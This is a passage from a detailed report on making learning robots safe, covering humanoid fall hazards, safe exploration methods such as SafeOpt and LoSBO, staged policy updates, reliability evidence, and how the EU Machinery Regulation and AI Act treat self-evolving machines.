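A two-legged robot may have no such state while it is upright. It has to keep adjusting its balance, so an emergency stop that cuts the power will make it fall. Mint reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). The German company Neura Robotics makes one that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 630 joules. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but the limit in the table above for blunt contact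 with the chest is 1.6 joules.

A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can also hit someone 1.7 metres away if it falls, well beyond the 1.19 metres calculated for the arm. Designers could replace the braking manoeuvre with one that ends in a crouch. If crouching took 1 second and the reaction time stayed the same, a person could walk 1.76 metres before the robot finished. Crouching would also need working motors and power, which may be what has failed.

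Neura's founder told Mint that its robot tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself. Dexmate, an American company, avoids the balance problem by using a heavy wheeled base. Agility, another American maker, uses the older method of keeping people away: its robots at a car-parts factory work inside a plexiglass cage. Makers say they know of no serious injury from a humanoid, but Mint mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China.

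According to ZDNet Korea, ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that can fall over when they lose power, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing robots. The committee defined the scope this way because its members found it hard to agree on what counts as a humanoid. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, expects publication around May 2028. ISO has also set up a working group on data sets for humanoid robots, which she expects to discuss what data are needed to make AI-based humanoids safe and reliable.

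## How can learning during operation be kept safe and its results checked?

A safety filter covers only the hazards included in its calculation, and a less careful policy gives the filter more chances to fail. Manufacturers can therefore also restrict what a robot tries while it learns, and check what it has learned before the robot uses it near a person.

### Trying only settings that should be safe

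*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method that starts from at least one setting already known to be safe. The method uses the results so far to calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for every other setting. It then tries only settings whose pessimistic estimate meets the safety limit.

The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results. For each setting, the model gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger for settings unlike those already tried. The pessimistic estimate is μ − *k*σ, and many engineers set *k* to 2.

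Suppose the handover arm can approach the worker's hand at 100, 150 or 200 millimetres per second. The margin is the force limit minus the peak contact force, so it must not fall below zero. Engineers know that the slowest speed is safe. Before any trial, they assume that the margin at each speed has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 newtons, with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring speeds and 0.81 between the slowest and the fastest. For simplicity, the force sensor has no error. The margin is 8 newtons in the first handover, at 100 millimetres per second, and 6 newtons in the second, at 150.

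| Speed (mm/s) | Mean after one trial (N) | Pessimistic estimate (N) | Mean after two trials (N) | Pessimistic estimate (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 150 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 6.5 | −5.1 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

After the first trial, the arm may try 150 but not 200. The second trial raises the pessimistic estimate for 200 above zero, so the arm may try that speed next. If the second margin had been 5 newtons instead of 6, the estimate for 200 would have been −0.9, and the arm would never have tried the highest speed, even if it was safe.

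According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), SafeOpt narrows the permitted settings to those that might be the best and those that might make others permissible. It then tries the one with the most uncertain result.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability the engineers choose, every trial in the whole sequence is safe and the method gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. But the proof requires a much larger *k* than 2:

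*k*² = 2*B* + 300γ ln³(*t*/δ)

Here *t* is the trial number and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. *B* limits how complicated the unknown function can be, and γ measures how much information *t* trials can provide. On the first trial, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, *k* is at least 90. The pessimistic estimate for 150 millimetres per second would then be about −270 newtons, and the arm would never leave its starting speed.

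In practice, engineers use smaller values. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) set *k* to 2 in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, and report that a real quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) tuned its own controller without failures. They counted a setting as safe if the quadrotor performed well enough. But a controller that follows its path closely on average can still overshoot, so Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) separated safety from performance in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. Their method can set limits on several quantities at once, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. It can also use what it learned at one flying speed when it starts learning at another. The handover arm could similarly use what it learned with one worker when it starts with another.

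Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that these practical versions have lost their guarantee. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the proven bound with a rule of thumb. The full paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), found that *k* = 2 led to unsafe trials in simulation even under fairly favourable conditions. A newer formula gives proven bounds only slightly wider than those from the usual rules of thumb, but engineers still have to supply *B*, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates *B* from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting method.

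Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, needs only limits on measurement error and on how quickly the result can change from one setting to the next. For the arm, engineers could calculate the second limit from physics. If a hand behaves like a spring of stiffness *s*, the peak force at speed *v* is *v*√(*ms*), where *m* is the arm's effective mass. With 4 kilograms and 2,500 newtons per metre, the force rises by 5 newtons for each step of 50 millimetres per second. A margin of 6 newtons at 150 millimetres per second therefore guarantees a margin of at least 1 newton at 200. But a braced hand four times as stiff would double the rise to 10 newtons, so the margin at 200 would no longer be guaranteed.

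All these methods suit a robot with a few adjustable settings. SafeOpt and LoSBO compare combinations of settings from a fixed list, and ten values for each of six settings give a million combinations. Fiedler and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't need the list, but they describe it as suitable for a moderate number of settings, which is far fewer than the billions of parameters in a VLA.

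### Restricting the robot when data contradict the model

A safety filter with a fixed model of the robot intervenes too late if a worn brake has lengthened the stopping distance. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that uses data to correct the model and restricts the robot when new measurements contradict the model.

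The framework uses a simple model of the robot's motion and treats everything the model leaves out as a disturbance. Subtracting the predicted acceleration from the measured one gives the disturbance at that moment. From these values, a Gaussian process estimates a range for each position and speed that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability. The software then calculates the safe set, meaning all positions and speeds from which a fallback controller can avoid a collision however the disturbance varies within that range. The learning controller can take any action inside the safe set, and the fallback controller takes over at the edge.

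Suppose a quadrotor is falling at 2 metres per second and its motors can slow it by 5 metres per second squared. If the disturbance is assumed to reduce that deceleration by at most 1.5, the fallback controller has at least 3.5 left and needs up to 2² / (2 × 3.5) = 0.57 metres to stop the fall. A gust that reduced it by 3 would raise the stopping distance to 1 metre, so a quadrotor that started braking at a height of 0.57 metres would hit the floor.

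Recalculating the safe set can take seconds or minutes, so the software also makes a quicker check. It uses the latest measurements to calculate the probability that the disturbance is still within the assumed range. This probability starts at 95%. If new data shift the estimated disturbance by one standard deviation and its uncertainty stays the same, the probability falls to 83%, and a shift of two standard deviations lowers it to 48%. If the probability drops below a chosen threshold, the fallback controller takes over, even if the robot is well inside the safe set. The learning controller can resume once the probability recovers.

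Fisac and colleagues tested this on real quadrotors that were learning to fly up and down between set heights. In one flight, the learning controller started with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor immediately fell. The fallback controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller could make the quadrotor climb, and after 60 it could roughly follow the planned heights. The interventions slowed its learning at first, because flying under the fallback controller provided little information about the learning controller's own commands.

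In a second flight, the software calculated a new safe set after ten seconds, but that was too little data and the set was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the assumed range, and the fallback controller kept the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the software calculated a smaller set, and the quadrotor went back to flying low.

In the last experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that disturbed the quadrotor most strongly near the floor. The quadrotor hit the floor repeatedly without the quick check, but with the check it detected the unexpected disturbance and stayed out of the affected area.

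These flights demonstrate the method on real machines but do not measure a failure rate. The quick check guarantees safety only locally, because a stronger version that covers the whole safe set takes too much computation. The model had only two variables, height and vertical speed. With 50 values for each, the software has to consider 2,500 combinations, whereas an arm with six joints has twelve variables and would require about 2 × 10²⁰. Fisac and colleagues note that splitting a problem into parts can reduce this number. They also assume that the disturbance depends only on the robot's position and speed, which is not true when the disturbance comes from a worker who changes their mind.

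### Calculating what a robot could learn, and how soon

A robot that learns about the person beside it may not learn quickly enough to avoid a collision. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) show in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* how to calculate how long the robot needs to learn. They treat the learning algorithm as a dynamical system whose state is the robot's current estimate, which changes with the data the robot observes. Engineers can then use reachable sets, which normally describe where a robot arm could go, to find which estimates the robot could reach and how soon.

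Suppose the handover arm is estimating whether the worker will reach for the left or the right tray, and it observes the worker's hand ten times a second. Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the right tray by

P(movement | right tray) / P(movement | left tray)

In this example, the worker is heading for the right tray, and this ratio is 3 for a clear movement and 1.25 for an ambiguous one. To assign the right tray a 90% probability, the arm needs odds of 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, it reaches them after two clear movements or ten ambiguous ones, so learning takes between 0.2 and 1 second. If the arm starts by assigning the left tray a 90% probability, the odds have to rise by a factor of 81, which takes between 0.4 and 2 seconds. A safe plan would have to keep the arm clear of both trays for those 2 seconds.

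Bajcsy and colleagues find the shortest time by assuming the person moves as informatively as possible, and the longest by assuming the person moves as uninformatively as possible. For the longest time, they allow only movements that are reasonably likely for someone with that goal. Without this restriction, the calculation would have to cover a person who deliberately misled the robot.

They applied this to the case described earlier, in which a simulated driverless car turns left while an oncoming car might turn or go straight. The table shows averages over several starting speeds. A negative gap means the cars overlapped.

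| When the car commits to one prediction | Initial estimate | Distance left to its goal (m) | Smallest gap between cars (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 6.88 | 0.73 |
| After 0.33 seconds, a rule of thumb | Correct | 5.13 | 0.19 |
| | Even | 6.10 | −0.76 |
| | Wrong | 5.13 | −1.55 |
| After the longest learning time | Correct | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| | Even | 3.42 | 0.55 |
| | Wrong | 5.25 | 0.54 |

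Waiting for the calculated time kept the average gap positive even when the initial estimate was wrong, and the car still made more progress than one that never committed. But the standard deviations between runs, 0.77 to 0.88 metres, were larger than the average gaps, so a positive average does not rule out collisions in some runs.

In another calculation, a robot in a bookshop had to notice that a pedestrian was not walking to the door as expected. Even with the most informative movements, this took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. At the assumed walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person would cover up to 1.6 metres in that time. Detection took longest in corners and narrow spaces, because every path the person could take there could also lead to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more cautious around people in confined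 spaces.

A robot's initial assumption also affects how quickly it learns a person's preferences. In one example, a robot that started by assuming someone mainly wanted to avoid obstacles needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that they mainly wanted to reach their goal. A different initial assumption let it learn any of the preferences considered in under 2.2 seconds. A manufacturer could choose the initial assumption before delivery.

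All these results come from calculations and simulations in which the robot estimated a single number. Nobody can yet calculate which behaviours a VLA could reach by updating billions of parameters.

### Checking a new behaviour before the robot uses it

Rushby's proposal to complete part of the certification during operation could also apply to tasks that a worker teaches the arm. Eder and colleagues explain that software could derive a monitor for this purpose from a formal model of the safety requirements. Developers normally produce such monitors before release, but software could also generate them during operation from models of the robot's components and the requirements.

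For example, a general rule might require pointed objects to stay at least 10 centimetres from a hand. When a worker teaches the arm to pass a screwdriver, software could combine this rule with the screwdriver's recorded length of 20 centimetres to produce a monitor that tracks its tip. But if the worker picked up a 25-centimetre screwdriver, the tip could come within 5 centimetres of a hand without setting off an alarm. The information used to generate a monitor automatically therefore still needs to be checked.

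Eder and colleagues also suggest building the requirements into the learning algorithm, so that it considers only policies that satisfy them. They present both this idea and the generated monitors as research questions and report no experiment.

RoboSAPIENS, a research project funded by the European Commission, has designed a more complete procedure. It extends an existing scheme in which software monitors a system, analyses any change, plans a response and carries it out. The project adds a step called "legitimate" between planning and execution, in which software tests the planned response in a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings, and may also run experiments on the robot itself. If the response fails, the software has to make another plan, or people can update the system by hand.

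One intended use is a robot that takes apart old laptops. If a screw will not turn, the robot could plan to change tools or press harder. In the legitimate step, the robot would simulate the new plan before trying it, and it would record the result for later use.

A separate checker sits between this software and the robot. The simulation might place a worker on the wrong side of the bench and so approve an unsafe plan, so the checker tests the plan's assumptions and enforces basic safety rules. It also checks experiments that the robot performs to learn, and allows them only in safe conditions.

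RoboSAPIENS planned trials with the disassembly robot, mobile factory robots, a ship and a production line that people share with robots. The project's description of the design contains no results from these trials, so the procedure remains a proposal. Delay is likely to be a problem on the shared production line, where a person's sudden change of direction is meant to trigger a new plan. If the simulation took one second, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would move 1.6 metres before it finished. A shield that can stop the arm within milliseconds would still have to protect the person until then.

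### Releasing updates in stages

A manufacturer has more time to check an update if the robot does not use new parameters as soon as it learns them. For the handover arm, the procedure could have five stages:

1. **Learn in a copy.** The arm keeps working with its current policy while a copy trains on the recorded handovers.
2. **Test against old cases.** Engineers run the copy on a stored set of situations, including rare ones. If the arm has spent two weeks filling boxes alone, this is where they would find that it no longer slows down enough for a hand.
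3. **Run without authority.** The copy receives live camera images and computes commands, but only the old policy moves the arm. Software records where the two disagree and how often the safety filter would have blocked the copy.
4. **Release gradually.** A few robots use the new version first, at reduced speed or with people out of reach.
5. **Roll back if necessary.** The robots return to the old version if they meet a condition that engineers set in advance, such as one unexplained contact.

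Tests that use old recordings or live images cover only the situations that the old policy produced. If the old policy moved the arm behind the coffee cup but the copy would have moved it in front, the test can't show whether the worker would have pulled their hand away. Engineers need simulations or staged trials to see what happens after the two versions diverge.

Gradual release limits the damage from a fault that the earlier stages missed. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous movement once every 500 hours. If 1,000 robots used it around the clock for a week, they would make about 336 such movements. Ten robots would make about three, and the chance of at least one would still be 97%.

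To roll a robot back to an earlier version, the manufacturer has to restore the old parameters along with any stored memories and settings that affect its behaviour. Otherwise, the old parameters may produce actions that nobody has tested. Conditions may also have changed since the old version was in use. A worker who has got used to the new version will have to adjust again, and an old policy with a lighter grip may drop brackets if the finger pads have since worn down.

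The procedure delays learning. If a worker with an injured wrist needs a gentler handover today, an update that arrives next week is of little use. A manufacturer could let the arm immediately adjust a few settings, such as speed and reach, within tested limits, and send all other changes through the five stages.

### How much evidence a weekly update leaves

Suppose a manufacturer updates 1,000 robots every week and they work around the clock. Each version then runs for 1,000 × 168 = 168,000 hours. By the 3/*N* rule, a week without a dangerous failure shows only that the rate is below about 1.8 per 100,000 hours. That limit is 18 times too high to demonstrate a rate of one per million hours. A version that failed 1.8 times per 100,000 hours would cause three dangerous failures in an average week, but would still have a 5% chance of causing none in its first week.

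The manufacturer would have to leave a version unchanged for about 18 weeks to demonstrate one in a million, or 75 weeks if the robots worked only 40 hours a week.

Results are easier to check when all the robots share one policy. If each robot learned separately from its own worker, each version of the policy would have only 168 hours of evidence, about as much as the 10,000 handovers provided in the earlier example.

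If an independent stop circuit provides most of the protection, as in the earlier safety argument, the policy needs only 300 hours without a dangerous movement. The fleet of 1,000 robots gathers these in 18 minutes, but that would not include the night shift or the Monday delivery of a different bracket, so the manufacturer would still have to test longer to cover normal conditions. A robot with its own version of the policy would need almost two weeks, so it could not finish before the next weekly update.

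### When old evidence still counts

Some evidence remains valid after a policy update. Reliability data on the stop circuit still apply as long as the new policy does not wear the circuit out faster or move the arm in ways the circuit's sensors cannot detect. Evidence about the policy itself is harder to reuse, but engineers do not always have to collect all of it again.

If two versions do exactly the same thing in a handover, they succeed or fail together. The new version can therefore be more dangerous only in handovers where it acts differently:

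λ(new) ≤ λ(old) + *rp*

Here λ is the number of dangerous movements per hour, *r* is the number of handovers per hour in which the versions differ, and *p* is the probability that the new version moves dangerously in such a handover.

Suppose tests have shown that the old version makes fewer than 0.01 dangerous movements an hour. The arm makes 60 handovers an hour, and the versions differ in one in 1,000, so *r* is 0.06 an hour. Engineers then stage 180 representative handovers in which the versions differ, and see no dangerous movements. By the 3/*N* rule, *p* is below 1/60, so the update adds at most 0.001 dangerous movements an hour, which raises the limit to 0.011. At one handover a minute, this takes three hours instead of another 300 hours. Because each test result holds with 95% confidence, the combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence.

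The allowance grows with every update. After ten updates of this size, the limit would double to 0.02 and the confidence in it would be lower, so the manufacturer would eventually have to repeat the full 300 hours.

"Exactly the same" is also a strict condition. Retraining a VLA will probably shift almost every movement slightly. Engineers could count paths within 5 millimetres of each other as equal, but only if the arm had at least 5 millimetres to spare in the old tests. An arm that previously cleared a hand by 3 millimetres could hit it after a 5-millimetre shift.

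Evidence can also cover a range of settings instead of one version. If engineers have shown that every approach speed between 100 and 150 millimetres per second meets the force limit, and software keeps the arm within that range, the arm can adjust its speed every day without new tests of contact force. This is the most practical option for a robot that adapts continuously but has only a few settings to adjust.

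For a large network that changes throughout, most of the remaining evidence is about the update process. If 50 updates have passed the same checks and none has caused a dangerous failure, the chance that the next one will is below about 6%, by the same rule. This assumes that the next update resembles the previous ones and that people would have noticed a failure. It would not apply to an update that comes with a new camera or a new training method.

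## What does the law require of machines that have learned or still learn?

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer usually decides whether the evidence for a robot's safety is good enough to put it on sale. The manufacturer assesses the risks, checks the machine against a list of safety requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For some categories of machine, it also needs a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

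The EU Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. Two of the concerns behind the reform were that software updates can change a machine's behaviour after sale and that manufacturers might not be able to fully assess the risks of machine learning beforehand. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the new rules refer to autonomy and self-evolving behaviour rather than to "AI" or "robots". They still cover most robots, because most meet the definition of machinery: linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system.

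The Regulation does not apply to household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, so some home robots may fall outside it. Robots that reached the market under the old directive can stay on sale, but Launer and Karrasch (2026) point out in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* that a substantial modification can bring an older machine under the new rules.

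### When a notified body has to check

Two of the six categories that always require a notified body involve machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, if the manufacturer sells them separately. Item 6 covers the same kind of system when it is built into a machine.

Both items depend on whether the learning system performs a safety function. If a conventional stop circuit protects the worker at the handover bench, the arm's motion policy performs no safety function. The manufacturer could then sell, without any outside check, an arm that retrains itself every night, while a network that decides when the arm must stop might need a check. The technical report TR 5469 is stricter about the motion policy. If the policy can change how often the stop circuit has to act, the report's scheme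 allows it to learn only before deployment.

The exemption no longer applies if the manufacturer relies on the policy for protection. For example, if the risk assessment depends on the policy to keep the gripper away from the worker's face, the policy performs a safety function too.

For item 6, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). This keeps the assessment manageable, but it could miss the problem noted earlier, in which a new motion policy moves the arm to where its safety sensors have a poor view.

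The manufacturer can choose to have a notified body examine one specimen of the design, verify each unit or assess the manufacturer's quality system. The certificate for a specimen lasts at most five years. A detector that received weekly updates would go through about 260 versions in that time, so examining one specimen suits a fixed detector better. Assessing the quality system looks more practical for frequent updates.

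### Limits on what a machine may learn

The safety requirements apply whether or not a notified body is involved. The table lists those most directly relevant to learning. The requirements on task, correction and communication apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with some autonomy.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the handover arm |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment includes hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour | If the arm will learn to reach further, the manufacturer assesses the longest reach before delivery |
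| The machine does not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Software or hardware confines the arm to the bench, whatever it learns |
| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a hazardous way, including during a learning phase | The arm cannot learn to move too fast near a hand |
| People can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | The operating company can stop the learning or restore an earlier version |
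| Software-based safety systems record data on their safety decisions, kept for one year | The hand detector logs why it did or did not stop the arm |
| Where relevant, the machine tells operators what it is going to do and why | A lamp shows which tray the arm will reach into |

The ban on hazardous changes would cover the arm described earlier, which no longer slowed down enough near a hand after two weeks of filling boxes alone. Detecting the problem at the next handover would be too late. The manufacturer could comply by limiting a few adjustable settings to tested ranges, but a VLA that updates all its parameters would probably need a separate safety filter.

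"Defined task" is also difficult to apply to a VLA, which accepts instructions in ordinary language. A manufacturer could define the task as handing over brackets at one bench, which is easy to test but gives up much of the VLA's flexibility. Defining it as "handling objects as instructed" would allow almost anything, so the limit would do little to protect the worker.

The logs would help with only part of an accident investigation. The one-year rule covers safety software, so it does not require a manufacturer to keep the camera frames and random seed needed to replay the motion policy's commands. A separate rule requires the machine to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years. Both logs are only for showing an authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements.

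The duty to communicate raises another problem, because a lamp can show what the arm will do but not why. A VLA could explain the motion in words, but its explanation might not match the actual cause. The duty also covers only operators, who include people cleaning or repairing the machine but not passers-by.

Under the Regulation, if the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet a requirement fully, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. This could matter for VLAs, but the Regulation does not specify how close is enough.

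### Why planned learning may not count as a modification

A large enough change to a machine already in service can trigger a new assessment. The legal term is "substantial modification", and a physical or digital change has to meet three conditions to count as one:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes extra protection necessary. This means either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

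Learning that the manufacturer planned does not meet the first condition for a substantial modification. If the arm comes with a function that adjusts its speed to each worker, a rise in speed does not count as one, even if it increases the risk. The manufacturer still has to prevent hazardous changes and assess the intended ones before sale. Launer and Karrasch likewise conclude that manufacturers have to consider planned updates during design.

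The definition does not specify how detailed the plan must be. "The arm will improve with experience" and "the approach speed will stay between 100 and 150 millimetres per second" could both describe planned learning, but engineers can test only the second. A vague plan also makes it harder to say which hazards were foreseeable as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

Unplanned learning can also fall outside the definition of a substantial modification. Suppose an arm unexpectedly learns to swing past the worker's head, and engineers fix this by restoring the previous parameters. The change was dangerous, but it falls outside the definition because it did not require a new guard or extra strength. The manufacturer would still have to act, because it must correct, withdraw or recall a machine that it has reason to believe does not meet the requirements.

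### What counts as self-evolving behaviour?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover every model that acquired its behaviour through machine learning, including models with fixed parameters, or, more narrowly, only systems that can keep changing during use.

Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, argues for the broad reading, in which the rules concern a system's capability to adapt, not when it learns. A network trained to detect faults in a machine can respond to patterns it has never seen, even with fixed parameters. In Intertek's view, this flexibility makes the network less predictable than a conventional program, so it should face the same legal checks as a system that is still learning. Intertek accepts that continued learning brings extra problems, such as catastrophic forgetting. It refers to research and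 expert interpretations without identifying them, and it would gain business if more products needed assessment.

Launer and Karrasch state the narrow reading most plainly, saying that a system that has finished training and no longer develops is not covered. Their slides do not argue the point, but there are good reasons for it in the legal text. Items 5 and 6 mention both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats these as two separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, mentioning self-evolving behaviour would add nothing. The safety requirements also refer to an "intended evolution" during the machine's life and to a "learning phase", which fit a system that changes after sale better than one that has stopped changing.

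The preamble to the Regulation is less clear. In *Regulierte Intelligenz*, Gorenflos López (2025), of the German machinery association VDMA, quotes a passage from it that exempts software from compulsory outside assessment if the software cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network cannot learn in use, but it may not meet the second condition because engineers trained it instead of programming its responses. Gorenflos López presents the exempt software as one extreme. The other is software that can learn and performs functions without a finite definition, and he sees many possible gradations between the two.

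The definition of an AI system in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (quoted in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, 2025). Mücke and Hubert (2025) conclude that an image detector trained once offline is not adaptive in this sense. Their conclusion supports the narrow reading only by analogy, because the AI Act uses a different term and came later.

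The purpose of compulsory assessment provides a better argument for the broad reading. The Commission can add a category of machinery to the strictest list if the category presents a serious inherent risk and meets one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both conditions can apply to a frozen network. A detector that fails to recognise a hand in a reflective glove is dangerous even if it no longer learns. But the Commission could also use this power to list trained detectors explicitly, so the existing wording does not have to be read broadly to cover them.

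The narrow reading therefore fits the wording better, although there is a sound safety reason for the broad one. A cautious manufacturer might still prepare for the broad reading, because paying for an unnecessary assessment is better than selling a product without a compulsory one.

### What the official guide has settled

The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but the guide will not be binding. The Commission describes it as purely supportive in its draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). During a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text over an interpretation in the guide.

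The first chapters do not resolve the dispute. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, four draft chapters appeared on 19 October 2026, and the expert group approved them on 5 November. They cover seats and restraints, vibration, overhead power lines, and protection against tampering. The chapter on tampering also explains two parts of the rules on control systems, but not the part that restricts changes during a learning phase.

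A separate group is working on safety functions that use AI. As of October, the guide's editors had not yet fully approved the group's draft. The Commission planned to publish the whole guide in the last quarter of 2026.

### A fixed person detector under both readings

Suppose the handover arm has a camera and a neural network that recognises hands and stops the arm when one comes too close. Engineers trained the network before delivery, and its parameters never change. It performs a safety function, so whether items 5 and 6 apply depends on the meaning of "self-evolving".

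| Reading | Detector sold separately | Detector built into the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Notified body required | Notified body required, but only for the detector |
| Narrow | Manufacturer may assess it alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise notified body required | Manufacturer may probably assess it alone |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they meet the law. The Regulation's second list includes protective devices that detect people, and manufacturers of products on that list can do without a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover everything relevant. On the narrow reading, this rule applies to the separately sold detector.

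Those standards may not be ready. In April 2026, the Commission and the standards bodies were reviewing about 670 existing standards and planned to mark those that did not fully cover new requirements, including AI safety. Until suitable standards exist, the manufacturer of a separately sold detector will probably need a notified body under either interpretation.

The dispute matters more for the built-in detector. Item 6 explicitly covers embedded systems that learn, but the second list has no matching entry for embedded person detectors. On the narrow reading, the arm would seem to belong to no listed category, and the manufacturer could assess the whole arm itself. Two identical networks could then go through different procedures because one is built into the arm and the other is supplied as a separate unit.

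If the detector kept learning at work, the manufacturer would need a notified body under either reading. The manufacturer would also have to show that no update could make the detector miss hands in a hazardous way. This is hard to show for a large network, so the rule on hazardous changes may lead manufacturers to keep such detectors fixed, even though the Regulation does not prohibit learning during operation.

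### How the Digital Omnibus changed the position of machinery

The meaning of "self-evolving" would originally also have affected duties under the AI Act. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products and those products need outside assessment. On the broad reading, the fixed detector would have met both conditions. Gorenflos López lists the resulting duties, which include risk management, control of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

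In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk duties. Instead, delegated acts are to apply to machinery by August 2028. These are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law.

The preamble says the rules were simplified partly because standards and national assessment arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Overlap between laws was another concern. Launer and Karrasch show that a networked machine with an AI safety function could fall under the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act at once. For other regulated products, the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where the product's own rules provide equivalent protection.

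Having several laws to comply with is a weaker reason for moving machinery than it seems, because the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to combine much of the work. Launer and Karrasch note that one set of technical documents could cover all the laws and that the same authority would supervise the machine under both the AI Act and machinery law. Notified bodies for machinery had also prepared to check the AI Act's requirements without becoming full notified bodies under that Act.

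Workers might also wait up to a year longer for rules equivalent to the AI Act's duties for machinery, which were originally due in August 2027. Until then, the Machinery Regulation applies without them. None of its requirements described above deals directly with the quality of training data, which affects whether a detector learns to recognise a gloved hand. Mahler points out that the AI Act also protects human rights, while the Machinery Regulation focuses on health and safety. A camera that watches a worker all day could be physically safe and still intrude on their privacy. How much protection is lost depends on what the Commission puts in the delegated acts.

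The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to the preamble, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation, convenience or better performance do not count. The fixed detector is still a safety component under this test, but the arm's motion policy probably is not. The earlier definition also included components whose failure endangers people, so a motion policy that can drive a gripper into a hand could have qualified.

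### Changes agreed before sale

Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a more precise rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider then does not need a new assessment each time the system makes such a change.

For a hand detector that learns, the documentation might allow updates to change the detection threshold within a stated range, as long as the detector still passes a fixed set of tests. An assessor could examine the range and the tests before the first sale. The documentation would not cover an update that changed something else, such as the kinds of objects the detector recognised.

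The Machinery Regulation exempts a change if the manufacturer foresaw or planned it, without requiring that anyone has already assessed a written description of it. However, it prohibits hazardous changes even if the manufacturer planned them, so a vague plan does not make it legal for a robot to learn something dangerous.

Since the Omnibus, Article 43(4) no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission could include a similar rule in the delegated acts. Such a rule would suit a robot with a few adjustable settings. But for a VLA that updates all its parameters, developers could describe in advance only the update procedure and the tests each version must pass.

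### Liability for what a robot has learned

Meeting the safety requirements does not settle who pays if somebody is hurt. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Launer and Karrasch explain that software and AI systems now count as products, and that safety requirements help determine whether a product is defective. If an injured person has a plausible claim, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence.

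Under the Directive, courts also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability simply by showing that the arm was safe on delivery and learned the dangerous movement later. If the fault comes from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls, it cannot use the usual defence that the defect did not exist at the time of sale.

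### When a worker taught the robot

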